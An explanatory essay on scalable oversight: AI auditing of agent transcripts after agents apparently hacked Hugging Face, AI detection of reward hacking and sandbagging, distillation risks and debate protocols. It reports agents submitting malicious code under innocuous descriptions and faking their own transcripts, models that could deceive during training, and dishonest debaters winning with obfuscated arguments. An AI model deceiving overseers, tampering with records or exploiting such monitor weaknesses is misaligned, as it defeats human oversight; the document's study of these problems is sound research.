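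The parallel investigators scored about 0.09 higher than a single AI judge on AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen sabotaged project as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1. Yudelson and colleagues report that the difference is within the noise, though a real improvement of that size would be well worth having. The work is still in progress, and so far it is weak evidence that splitting the search helps.

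In the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their method. They had about 1,300 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and reasoning, and many were millions of words or word fragments long. Three people could not have read these in six days, so they gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. These agents often managed several layers of further agents.

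The investigators searched the full set of transcripts twelve times, each time for one kind of behaviour, such as attempts to deceive people or to delete messages. The model explained each passage it picked out and rated its importance from 1 to 5. Other agents then read the highest-rated passages and a random selection, went back to the transcripts where necessary and wrote reports. The investigators used these reports to choose which excerpts to read themselves. The work used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, or about $300 per transcript.

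The AI readers did well on questions with a definite answer. The investigators picked 100 messages at random and had an agent search the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. It found the exact action for 93 of them and an author, or a likely one, for another six. The readers also helped estimate when each action took place. In about 139,000 cases where the investigators could check the estimate against a known time, the median error was about 12 seconds, although these cases mostly had other known times nearby.

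The readers did less well on questions of judgement. One missed a large amount of data when drawing an early chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. In one transcript, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocuous description. The reader's account did not make clear that this was deceptive, and a second reader suggested that the first might have been too harsh, partly because other agents had approved the submission. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about.

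The readers also produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, more than the investigators had time to read. The investigators could not rule out that the readers were lying. About 5 percent of the agents in the attack were running GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as the readers. METR believes that a competent human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the readers' errors, but it also says the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the available time without AI help.

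*How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) tested AI readers, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8, on records from an earlier METR collection that people had already labelled. At a setting where 5 percent of innocent records raised an alarm, the best readers caught nearly all of the reward hacking and about 80 percent of the sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do. People had staged most of the sandbagging by telling a model to sabotage its task and then removing these instructions from its written reasoning.

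False alarms are a bigger problem when misbehaviour is rare. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 records contain sandbagging. A reader with these error rates would flag 80 of them, along with 495 records without any, so about six in seven alarms would be false. Reducing false alarms means missing more real cases. Hall and Thompson therefore consider AI readers extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but do not think the models they tested could feasibly catch nearly every instance.

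### Knowledge that may not split

Some things are visible only when the parts are viewed together. Wu and colleagues describe a novel in which resentment builds through small details that are each too minor for a chapter summary but together form a major theme. Oversight has similar cases. In the study by Miao and colleagues, the bias lay in the agent's choice of which statistical analysis to report. Sabotage can also be hard to recognise in isolation. A comment on *research sabotage in ml codebases*, a post about the benchmark that Yudelson and colleagues used, points out that a sabotaged experimental design can be hard to tell from an ordinary design decision.

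Christiano and colleagues reply that the splitting does not need to be efficient. If ten copies working together do only 10 percent better than one, the model can still learn from them, and the next round starts from a higher level. The copies can work one after another, which suits tasks that are hard to divide among people, and they don't have conflicting interests or office politics. Human organisations often outperform individuals despite these problems. Christiano and colleagues also note that the trained model can treat a problem as a whole, because it learns from the group's answers and need not follow the group's steps.

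This approach helps more with slow progress than with blind spots. A group can do 10 percent better on average and still miss the same theme in every round, and the model trained on its answers will then probably miss it too. One remedy is to add questions about the overall pattern. For example, a reader with access to the agent's files could have exposed the problem in the statistical analyses by asking how many models the agent had fitted. The Hugging Face investigators did something similar when they linked messages to the agents that wrote and read them, then combined the links to reconstruct projects involving hundreds of agents.

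But somebody has to think of the right question. The investigators' first sweep for deception missed that agents had faked parts of their own transcripts. They discovered this in follow-up work and added a sweep for tampering, which found 96 cases but still missed some. Leike and colleagues propose having a second agent look for omissions, which might help, though that agent could overlook the same things as the first. Wu and colleagues suggest that a model could learn how to split a task instead of following a fixed rule, but doubt that this would catch themes spread thinly through a book.

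### Whether distillation keeps the process safe

Even if the group gives good answers, a model trained on them may not be safe. The group leaves a record of its sub-questions and answers that people can inspect. With the book summaries, for example, a reader who doubts a statement can often trace it to the original passage. A distilled model leaves no such record. It has learned to give the same answers as the group on the training questions, but it may reach them by a completely different procedure.

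Christiano and colleagues consider this freedom important because solving a problem in separate pieces can be much less efficient than considering it as a whole. But it also makes the model's behavior harder to guarantee. The group's reasoning shows why the group reached its answer, but little about how the model reaches the same one. The two could agree throughout training and then give different answers to an unfamiliar kind of question. A model could even deliberately give the expected answers during training and behave differently afterwards.

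*AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, separates the problem of deception in recursive reward modelling from the problem of giving accurate feedback. Good feedback can produce an accurate reward model, but people would also need tools for looking inside both the reward model and the agent to prevent deceptive behaviour. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes another safeguard, in which a person working with the model inspects it each time the training target changes. The person and the model together should be more capable than the model alone, which gives the inspectors an advantage. But the person depends on help from the model under inspection, and if it has learned to deceive, that help may be deceptive as well.

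Developers can also skip distillation and keep the group. Wu and colleagues did this with their book summaries. A single model trained to summarise a book in one step would have had to take in far more text at once, and would have saved little computation, since most of it was spent on the original passages. A group that stays together can still be inspected, but it must repeat all its work for every new question. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the experiments that led to the Hugging Face attack. At $300 per transcript, reading the records of 20,000 of them would cost about $6 million.

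## How debate lets a weak judge check long reasoning

Splitting up a question helps only if somebody thinks of the right sub-question. Debate gives that job to an AI system that has an incentive to find it. Irving, Christiano and Amodei came up with the method, described in *AI safety via debate* (2018), while trying to understand amplification. They think debate has an advantage over amplification because it could still work when no human would think of the question that exposes a bad answer.

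### The rules of the game

In the simplest version, two agents, usually called Alice and Bob, receive the same question. Each states an answer, and both may choose the same one. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge sees the question, the answers and the statements, and picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information. The winner scores 1 and the loser 0, so neither agent can gain except at the other's expense. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both agents when both seemed honest, but the two could then collude by telling lies that agree.

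Suppose Alice and Bob are debating where a traveller should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them has nothing to add that would change the judge's mind. If Alice switched to Hawaii halfway through, she would lose, because Bali is better than Alaska, her original answer.

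The judge reads only one of the many debates the agents could have had. If each statement could be any one of ten, six turns would allow a million debates. The one the judge reads is informative because both agents were trying to win. If Alice had a better reply about Bali, she would have used it. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go, where an amateur can often tell which of two professionals is stronger by seeing who wins, without understanding the moves.

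Debate depends on the assumption that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The main reason to think this may be true is that a lie has to fit with everything else the judge can check. Irving and colleagues tested this informally with a photograph of a cat or a dog, which two human debaters could see and the judge could not. Each debater could reveal a single pixel. If the honest debater says that a small patch is the cat's green eye, the liar might call it a blade of grass. But then there should be more green above or below the patch, so the liar has to lie about that too. Eventually the dispute narrows to one pixel, which the honest debater can reveal. People who knew how to play found it extremely difficult to lie.

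Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with a computer judge that had learned to recognise handwritten digits from six pixels. When the pixels were chosen at random, the judge was right 59.4 percent of the time. When an honest and a dishonest program took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9 percent of the time if the dishonest one had to name its false digit at the start, and 74.4 percent if it did not have to commit to a digit. However, neither program could fake a pixel, so the judge was protected from false evidence in a way that a judge of written arguments is not.

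### What perfect debaters could settle

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them, to work out how far debate could extend the range of questions a judge can decide. An algorithm that answers yes-or-no questions of length n runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n². For a question 100 symbols long, n² is 10,000, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. A computer doing a billion billion steps a second would need about 40,000 years to complete 2ⁿ steps.

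The class P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. NP contains those where every "yes" answer has a proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Deciding whether 100 guests can sit at ten tables with no two enemies together may take a long search, but anyone can quickly check a finished seating plan. PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Such an algorithm can explore a very large tree of possibilities by reusing the same memory for each branch. For example, it can work out who wins a board game under perfect play, provided the rules limit the game's length.

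Now replace the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm H. On its own, H can decide only problems in P. If Alice may supply a proof x, H can decide problems in NP, where the answer to question q is yes if some x makes H(q, x) equal 1. If Bob may then reply with y, the answer is yes only if Alice has an x that survives every possible reply:

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

Here ∃ means "there exists" and ∀ means "for all", and each further turn adds another symbol. A standard result is that every PSPACE problem has an equivalent statement of this alternating form, with a polynomial number of turns and a polynomial-time check at the end. If the statement is true, Alice has an opening move that keeps it true whatever Bob does, then another, and so on until H confirms that she has won. If it is false, Bob always has a reply that keeps it false. So when both play perfectly, the agent with the right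 answer wins.

For example, suppose Alice claims there are 78,499 primes below a million, one more than the true number. She must also say how many lie in each half of the range. The two figures have to add up to her total, so at least one is false. Bob picks a false one, Alice splits that half again, and after about 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to add pairs of figures and test whether that one number is prime.

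The proof assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power. For numbers up to 200 binary digits long, the debate would last about 200 rounds, but the fastest counting method Irving and colleagues cite would take around 10³⁰ steps. If Bob can't do the count, he doesn't know which half to attack. The proof also assumes a judge who applies H without error. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect any practical system to solve all of PSPACE. But the result suggests that the judge's limits need not hold the AI system back.

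In theory, a single agent can also convince a polynomial-time judge of any correct answer in PSPACE, but that method requires rewriting the judge's check as algebra. Human judgement can't be rewritten this way, because people can answer questions but can't supply the formula behind their answers. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, still want to do without the second agent, since debate needs two equally able agents and a reason for one of them to be truthful. In their single-agent protocols, the judge can rely on spot checks if the conclusion would stay the same even with a small fraction of the human judgements wrong, but not if it depends on every judgement. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) places a similar restriction on debaters.

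### Checking one step in a million

The judge of the prime-counting debate has to follow every round. Cross-examination, a method from 2019 research at OpenAI described in *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues), can reduce the judge's reading to almost nothing. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how little the judge needs to read. It treats a computation as a circuit, a network of simple gates that each turn two bits (zeros or ones) into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob then either accepts her work or names one gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads the number of that gate, looks up its output and two inputs, and checks whether the output follows from the inputs.

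If Alice's final answer is wrong, she must have written a wrong value for at least one gate, and Bob can name that gate. If she has been honest, there is no wrong gate for him to name. She can't change a value to suit his objection, because she wrote them all down before he chose a gate.

Naming one gate out of s takes log₂(s) bits, and the judge reads three more, so the total is at most

log₂(s) + 3

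For a million gates, log₂(s) is just under 20, and the judge reads about 23 bits. For a billion gates, the judge reads about 33 bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define the debate query complexity of a problem as the smallest number of bits that a judge must read to decide it correctly.

They then apply the same method to the judge's own reasoning. After an ordinary debate, Alice writes out the calculation that would lead the judge to a verdict, and Bob points to a mistake in it. For any problem that debate can efficiently decide, the judge therefore needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. No protocol can do much better if every one of the question's n bits matters, because a judge who reads k bits can consult at most 2ᵏ different places and so must read at least log₂(n) bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say the judge would need to read around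 20 bits for a question of a million bits, regardless of the problem's complexity. This is a little optimistic, because if the judge's calculation needed n² gates, their own bound would be 43. Both figures are small, but the theorem again assumes all-powerful debaters, and they leave open whether debates between real language models would scale this way.

Judging a debate may take a lot of human effort even if the judge reads only 23 bits. About 20 of those bits identify the gate, and checking a gate is trivial, but in a real task the disputed step might be whether a medical study has a serious flaw. That verdict is a single bit, yet an expert might need a day to reach it. The step may also involve ideas the judge doesn't know. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in which the judge must decide whether a statement about a "free functor" follows from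 three others. Someone who knows basic mathematics could probably decide this from the form of the statements alone. But a debater might slip in a statement that only looks logical, and Irving and colleagues expect readers to feel uneasy about the procedure.

Cross-examination also checks only whether Alice followed the agreed procedure. In the sales analysis described earlier, the program could have run without errors and still tested only one price. Bob can object to that only if the procedure includes choosing a suitable method.

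### Debaters with limited computing power

In the original game, an honest debater could lose because telling the truth takes too much computation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols that avoid this for a large class of problems. "Doubly efficient" means that the honest debater needs only a moderate amount of computation and the judge far less. For a procedure with T steps, the honest debater can win with work proportional to T log T, which grows not much faster than T, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

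In this model, human judgement is an oracle, a black box that answers questions without revealing how. The debaters use what they learned in training to predict what people would say, and only the judge consults real people. Alice writes out the whole procedure with her predictions, Bob points to one step he claims is wrong, and people answer the question at that step. The number of questions people have to answer does not grow with the length of the procedure.

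People often disagree, so another version of debate has Alice predict the probability that a person would give a particular answer. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps students learn and plans to leave out any study with a clear methodological flaw. Alice leaves one out and predicts that three-quarters of people would call it clearly flawed. If Bob objects, human raters examine the study, and Alice wins if the share who agree with her is close enough to three-quarters. Small errors in many predictions could add up, so the number of human answers needed depends on how sensitive the conclusion is to them. If changing every probability by at most δ changes the chance of a final "yes" by at most Kδ, that number grows with K². The honest debater then wins at least 60 percent of the time, and repeating the debate can raise this.

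The theorem establishes that human effort need not grow with the length of the reasoning, but the published protocol still requires too many human answers to be practical. With K equal to 1, the judge collects 192 × 150² × ln 100, or about 20 million, answers to the disputed question. A version that Brown-Cohen and colleagues checked in the proof language Lean uses different constants, and a better design might need far fewer answers. But the protocol has to distinguish shares of raters that differ by only 1/600. Reducing a poll's standard error to that level can take 90,000 people, and with K equal to 10 it can take 9 million.

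The protocols cover any problem whose solution people could check by reading a complete written argument of polynomial length, even if nobody would have time to read it. Alice can propose the plan herself, provided she justifies it in steps that people could check. Bob could then attack a sales analysis for trying only one price. The protocols don't cover answers that an AI system cannot lay out in such steps. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes how natural attempts to go further by splitting claims recursively, as in the prime count, run into obfuscated arguments, which are false arguments whose flaw neither debater can find with reasonable effort.

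Human judgement is also the standard of truth in this model. The protocol can handle random disagreement among raters, but if most of them share a mistake, Alice wins by predicting it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate could still work if the oracle were wrong on some questions.

### Whether debaters can learn to play well

These theorems establish that the honest debater has a winning strategy, but training still has to find it. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) object in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that the theory has largely ignored this problem. The theory assumes that the debaters know how the judge decides, but debaters who knew that could already work out the right answers and would have nothing to learn. Lechner and colleagues also expect AI systems to surpass people mainly by learning facts about the world that people don't know, and less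 through computing power.

Irving and colleagues had acknowledged part of this gap. They knew of no theory to explain why agents trained against each other should settle on perfect play. They also described a possible cycle in which both agents become honest, forget how to expose lies, and then lose to an agent that starts lying again. Despite the objection, the earlier theorems still hold as results about what a judge could verify with the help of skilled debaters, but they don't establish how many debates the training would take or whether it would succeed.

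Lechner and colleagues model training as a series of rounds. In each round, a Proposer answers a question, the Proposer and a Responder exchange arguments, and the judge gives a verdict. The debaters know only a set of possible judges and never see the correct answers. If they cooperate, the lowest limit on wrong answers that a deterministic strategy can guarantee equals the debate learning dimension. Roughly, this is the number of mistakes that the worst sequence of questions and verdicts can force on the best such strategy. If the dimension is infinite, no deterministic strategy can guarantee a limit on its mistakes.

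Debaters with opposing goals can do much worse. Consider a single yes-or-no question for which the Proposer can open with a stronger or a weaker argument. After the stronger one, the judge reaches the correct verdict whatever the Responder replies, but after the weaker one, the judge does whatever the Responder says. The debaters know neither the answer nor which argument is stronger. Suppose the Responder always concedes. A Proposer then has a one-in-four chance of starting with the wrong answer and the weaker argument, in which case it wins every round and never learns. This Responder still counts as optimal by its worst-case losses, because a perfect Proposer would beat any Responder every time. Lechner and colleagues therefore propose judging debaters by regret, which excludes losses that no reply could have prevented. A Responder that minimises regret always attacks, and the Proposer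 then makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average. But the flaw lies more in the worst-case definition than in training. A Responder rewarded for each win should learn to attack, because in this example attacking wins whenever conceding would, and also whenever the Proposer uses the weaker argument.

Even with regret as the goal, Lechner and colleagues give an example in which opposed debaters get half the questions wrong while cooperating ones make at most one mistake. The proof relies on a Proposer that keeps guessing on one special question even though the judge reveals the correct answer every time it comes up. This Proposer counts as optimal because any Proposer would do just as badly on some other sequence of questions. One that remembered the answer would have the same worst-case guarantee and make at most one mistake. So the example reveals a weakness in the worst-case standard, but it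 doesn't establish that competition prevents learning.

Cooperation would also remove debate's intended protection against collusion. Lechner and colleagues' cooperating debaters both want to minimise wrong answers, but developers can't reward that directly when they don't know the right ones. If developers instead rewarded both debaters for convincing the judge, the debaters could collude, which is the risk that led Irving and colleagues to make the game competitive.

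The results on judges' errors are more worrying, because a false verdict in debate can cause many more mistakes than a false answer in ordinary learning. In ordinary learning, where the learner is told the answers and k of them are false, good methods make about k mistakes plus a smaller number. For debate, suppose the answer to a question is either no or yes, and if it is yes, exactly one of 80 arguments can convince the judge. With a perfect judge, the debaters can try two arguments per round and find the answer within 40 rounds, giving 20 wrong answers along the way. Now suppose the judge wrongly rejects the convincing argument the first 50 times it comes up. Over 4,000 rounds, at most 50 false verdicts, or 1.25 percent of the total, lead to about 1,000 wrong answers on average, even with the best strategy. Lechner and colleagues prove that with k false verdicts, the number of mistakes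 can grow in proportion to k times the debate learning dimension, and that a randomised strategy can keep it below 16 times that product.

Random errors do less harm than errors at the worst possible moments. In another example, debaters learn nothing if the judge is wrong in a third of the rounds. If the judge were wrong in only a tenth, about two-thirds of the verdicts would still favor the right answer, and the debaters could find it by following the majority. But a judge who doesn't recognize the strength of one kind of argument will reject it every time, and debaters who learn from those verdicts will stop using it.

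## Arguments whose flaws are too costly to find

A debate can end in the wrong verdict even if the judge makes no mistakes. In the protocols described so far, Bob defeats a false argument by naming a step that is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues could limit the judge's reading to about 23 bits for a million-gate circuit because they gave Bob unlimited computing power to find that step. Real debaters have limited computing power, so a dishonest one can use an obfuscated argument, which both debaters may know is false but whose flaw neither can find with a reasonable amount of computation.

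Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes, to illustrate the problem. A quick test proves that the number isn't prime, but nobody has published its factors. In a slightly tidied version of the example, Alice claims that it is prime anyway. A number that isn't prime must have a prime factor no larger than its square root, so she only has to rule out prime factors up to that size. She splits this range at a point where a factor is equally likely to be on either side, and claims that neither part contains one. Bob knows from the test that one of these claims is false, but he doesn't know which. If he could always tell, he could keep halving the range until he had factored the number.

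Simple recursive debate settled the earlier dispute over the number of primes, but it fails here because Bob has to guess at every split. After 20 splits, the chance that he is still looking at the part with the factor is less than one in a million. The judge will almost certainly end up checking a true statement, and Alice will win.

An honest argument can look just as suspicious. If Bob offers a proof that the test is reliable, Alice can reply that one of its steps must be false, though she can't say which. Whether the argument is honest or dishonest, the judge sees a long argument and an opponent who can't point to a flaw. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge, because Bob could explain that factors are very hard to find, so failing to find one proves little. They worry more about subjects where the honest debater has no such explanation.

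### How the problem turned up in human debates

Barnes and Christiano found these arguments while testing debate with people, on physics problems about icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. They chose judges who passed a short test of attention and critical reasoning but got at least one easy physics question wrong. Early on, dishonest debaters won by evading questions or changing the meaning of an ambiguous word. New rules stopped most of this, but they didn't stop obfuscated arguments. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a debater could build one for every physics question in their study.

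To build such an argument, the debater looks for a related claim that is probably true if her answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if her answer is wrong. She argues that this claim is true and that her answer follows from it, then defends each part in the same way. In logic, for example, she can defend a false statement F by picking a statement A that has an even chance of being true and asserting both "A" and "if A, then F". If A is true, the second assertion is false; otherwise, the first is. She can split both assertions again by the same method, and exactly one of the resulting statements will always be false, so ten rounds produce 1,024 statements, of which 1,023 are true.

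Honest arguments about the same physics were long too. One had around 30 parts when less than half of it was written out. On the parts the judge could check, the debaters differed at most between near certainty and 96 percent, and the judge often had to be at least 99 percent sure of a part to side with the honest debater. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust a long argument only if a random search through it would turn up a flaw if it were wrong. The argument must therefore be not too long, or stay correct unless it contains many flaws. They expect the same limit to apply to amplification, and they believe many important decisions rest on arguments that meet neither condition. An expert can have good reason to be confident without being able to write down steps that a layperson could check.

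A reader of *Debate update* proposed a second debate about whether the first argument is obfuscated. This may work when the honest debater can explain why the argument is suspicious. But a debater who has solved hundreds of physics problems may only sense that the argument's approach makes things messy, and that won't convince a judge.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggests letting Bob test whether Alice can solve problems of the kind she claims to have solved. For RSA-2048, he could multiply two large primes of his own, so that he knows the factors, and ask her which part of the range contains the smaller one. If she does no better than chance, the judge has little reason to believe her about RSA-2048. The method works only if Bob can make a similar problem with a solution that he knows and Alice doesn't, which isn't possible for every kind of problem.

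### Letting Bob answer with probabilities

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, remove the need for Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, still splits the claim into parts. Bob, the estimator, only says how likely each part is to be true. A programmer reviewing code is often in this position, unable to find a bug but able to say where bugs are likely. The debate proceeds as follows:

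1. Alice answers the question yes or no. Bob gives the probability that the right answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, about right or too high. She then splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of answers to the subclaims.
4. A random draw from Bob's probabilities selects one combination, and a rule fixed in advance turns it into a yes or no for the claim above. Alice gains if this result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she predicted. If it differs in the opposite direction, she loses.
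5. Alice chooses a subclaim, and the next round tests Bob's probability for that subclaim in the same way.
6. In the last round, the judge's own answer replaces the random draw.

If the result is 1 for yes and 0 for no, Alice's reward in each round is

weight × direction × (result − Bob's probability)

where the direction is 1 if she said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right". Bob's reward is the same amount with the opposite sign. The weight increases by a fixed factor, ρ, from each round to the next. Alice also gets a small reward at the start if a random draw from Bob's first probability matches her answer.

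Suppose Alice claims that a range of numbers contains no factor, and splits the range into ten intervals, with a subclaim that each contains no factor. Bob knows the range contains a factor, so he gives her claim a probability of 0. He then says that exactly one interval contains the factor and that each is equally likely. Every draw from these probabilities makes one subclaim false, which agrees with his 0, so Alice gains nothing. She then picks an interval, which Bob believes has a 0.9 probability of containing no factor. If she says this is too low and the judge checks the interval, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, for an average of zero. To do better, she would have to know more than Bob about where the factor is.

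An honest Alice can make money from a dishonest Bob. If he calls a true claim unlikely but then gives accurate probabilities for its parts, the draw contradicts his first estimate and she gets paid. If he keeps lying, she follows the lie from round to round until the judge contradicts it. Later rounds carry more weight, so this gain exceeds her earlier losses.

But Bob can dispute a true claim with little penalty if the argument for it is too delicate. Suppose Alice correctly defends a claim that needs all of its 100 parts to be true. Bob can call the claim false and say that exactly one part is wrong, equally likely to be any of them, which gives each part a 99% chance of being true. He is completely wrong about the claim but only one percentage point off on each part, so Alice can gain almost nothing from his errors. An honest Bob would also give exactly the same estimates for an obfuscated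 argument.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require stability. Suppose each subclaim's answer changes with a probability of at most ε, and the changes may coincide in any pattern. A split is ρ-stable if, for every ε,

probability that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

A claim that needs all 100 of its parts has a ρ of 100, because changing one part at random (an ε of 1/100) is certain to overturn it. If a drug counts as effective when most studies support it, and two-thirds do, then overturning that majority takes errors in a quarter of the supporting studies, so ρ is 4. The first version of the paper, in 2025, had an error in its main theorem caused by a faulty definition of stability. Three of the paper's current authors found and corrected the error.

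### What the guarantee leaves out

The corrected theorem has one part for each debater. If Alice is honest, has a stable argument and can answer every subclaim in it, her average reward is at least 1/ρ^(d+1) whatever Bob does, where d is the number of levels of splitting. With a ρ of 4 and three levels, that is 1/256. Whatever Alice's strategy, Bob has one that limits her average reward to about 1/ρ^(d+1) multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly. If Alice maximises her reward, she therefore answers nearly all questions correctly, provided she has stable arguments for them. If she has only unstable arguments, she can lose even when she is right.

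This guarantee is average-case, meaning it covers a range of questions as a whole. A system that is right 99 percent of the time could still be wrong about every question of some rare and important kind. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say explicitly that the judge may not be able to tell who is right on a particular question.

The theorem also proves only that a suitable Bob exists. The proof uses the true answers at every step of constructing him, so nobody can carry out the construction, and developers would have to hope that training finds him. He may also need a very large amount of computation. The published limit on his size contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in a split. This factor is about a billion for ten subclaims and about 10⁸⁹ for 99. The open problems listed by UK AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, include the amount of computation Bob needs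 and how to bring back counterarguments, since the new Bob gives only numbers without explaining what is wrong.

Barnes praised the technical work but wrote that it should not much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. That seems right, because the original difficulty was telling dishonest obfuscated arguments apart from honest arguments with the same structure. The protocol stops a dishonest Alice from benefiting from an obfuscated argument, but it does so by rejecting those honest arguments too.

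### Checking one part at random

In 2026, Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and states the answer to each. If Bob shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to mistakes in these answers, she loses at once. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random for her to split in the next round. At the end, the judge answers the one remaining subclaim, and Alice loses if her answer differs from the judge's.

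Their example is an AI agent doing social science research. Suppose people would accept one of its statistical assumptions if most of the 99 published papers on the subject were correct and supported it. Alice claims that 66 of them meet both conditions. If the assumption is unjustified, at most 49 papers do, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are lies. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and have at least a one-in-four chance of finding a lie, without knowing anything about the papers. If Alice had claimed only 50 of the 99, a single lie would be enough to create a false majority, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it.

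Fractional block sensitivity turns this idea into a number that applies to any rule for combining subclaims. Give every subclaim a weight tᵢ of zero or more. Some sets of subclaims would overturn the conclusion if all their answers were reversed, and each such set must have a total weight of at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest total weight that meets this requirement:

minimise Σ tᵢ, subject to Σ tᵢ ≥ 1 over every set that would overturn the conclusion

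For the true answers, this equals the smallest ρ for which the split is stable. When Alice claims 66 papers, every such set contains at least 17 of them, so a weight of 1/17 per paper is enough, for a total of 66/17, or about 3.9. When she claims 50, each paper alone could overturn the majority, so each needs a weight of 1, for a total of 50.

Bob picks subclaims with probabilities proportional to these weights. If Alice's conclusion is false, correcting all her false answers would overturn it, so those answers form one of the sets whose weights add up to at least 1. The total weight is at most ρ, because Alice would otherwise have lost already. Bob therefore picks a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ.

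Over d levels, his chance of following a lie all the way to the judge is at least 1/ρᵈ. With 99 subclaims per split, three levels and a ρ of 4, that is at least one in 64. An exhaustive search would cover 99³, or 970,299, subclaims at the bottom level. Running the debate 293 times catches a false claim with 99 percent probability, and each run needs only one human answer. Doubly-efficient debate would need one human answer in total, but Alice would have to write out the whole argument, including all 970,299 subclaims.

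The calculation treats the judge's answers as the truth, but even rare random errors would affect the result. If the judge errs 1 percent of the time, an honest Alice has about a 95 percent chance of losing at least one of the 293 runs. Developers would therefore have to consider how often she loses, not just whether she ever does. An honest Alice would lose about 1 percent of runs and a dishonest one at least 2.5 percent, so developers could still tell them apart, but only with more runs.

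### Why the new guarantee is stronger

Li and colleagues' guarantee is worst-case, meaning it holds for each question separately. If Alice lies about a rare kind of question, Bob has the same minimum chance of catching her as on any other question.

The two protocols also need different training. Prover-estimator debate relies on a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower who knows that strategy chooses the best reply. The leader picks the strategy that gives it the best outcome after that reply. Alice leads, and it may take a different Bob to beat each version of her. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating Bob several times for every update to Alice, so that he stays close to the best reply.

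In a dominant-strategy equilibrium, each player has a strategy that is at least as good as any alternative, whatever the opponent does. Li and colleagues prove that an honest Alice with a suitable argument always wins, and that Bob's sampling rule works against every dishonest Alice, so developers don't have to keep adapting Bob as her strategy changes. Bob's rule is not quite dominant in a single run, because a Bob who knew where the lie was could go straight to it, but that advantage almost disappears over enough runs. Li and colleagues expect training to be much more stable with this kind of equilibrium, but neither paper tests its protocol on trained models.

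### The limit on black-box judges

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better while it treats human judgement as a black box. Suppose an argument for a true claim has a sensitivity of at least ρ at each of its d levels. They show that one can always make the claim false by reversing a small set of the human answers, chosen so that a checker who asks m questions has at most an m/ρᵈ chance of asking about any of them. If the checker asks about none of them, it sees the same answers and gives the same verdict whether the claim is true or false.

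To be right at least 90 percent of the time in either case, the checker must therefore ask at least 0.8 × ρᵈ questions. With three levels, that is 52 questions if ρ is 4, and about 776,000 if the claim needs all 99 parts at every level. The limit applies even if the checker sees the whole argument and has an honest Bob to help. The count includes the questions that Bob answers by predicting the judge, so he can't avoid the limit by doing the search himself.

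The proof assumes that the questions at the bottom are all different and that their answers can change in any combination, as though a person's view of one paper were unrelated to their view of another. But someone who accepts a statistical method in one paper will usually accept it in the next. A protocol that opened the black box by exploiting such patterns might need fewer questions.

It is unclear how much anyone can learn about the inner workings of human judgement. The classical single-agent proofs beat this limit, but they require someone to "read the code" of human judgement, which Li and colleagues think is implausible. Chen and colleagues show how much a known structure can help when the answers come from a database instead of a person. They encode the database as a polynomial, a formula made of sums and products. A checker can then verify a computation with a single query to the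 encoded database, even if the result depends on every entry. They see this as a first step towards doing the same for sources of answers that a simple machine-learning model could learn. Li and colleagues leave open whether partial knowledge of human judgement would be enough to beat the limit, or whether Bob could exploit the limits on Alice's own computing power.

### Which arguments can survive a mistake

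The value of both protocols depends on how many important questions have stable arguments. UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists a solution to obfuscated arguments among the conditions debate must meet. Alice needs only one stable argument for her answer, even if many others are unstable, and training would reward her for finding it.

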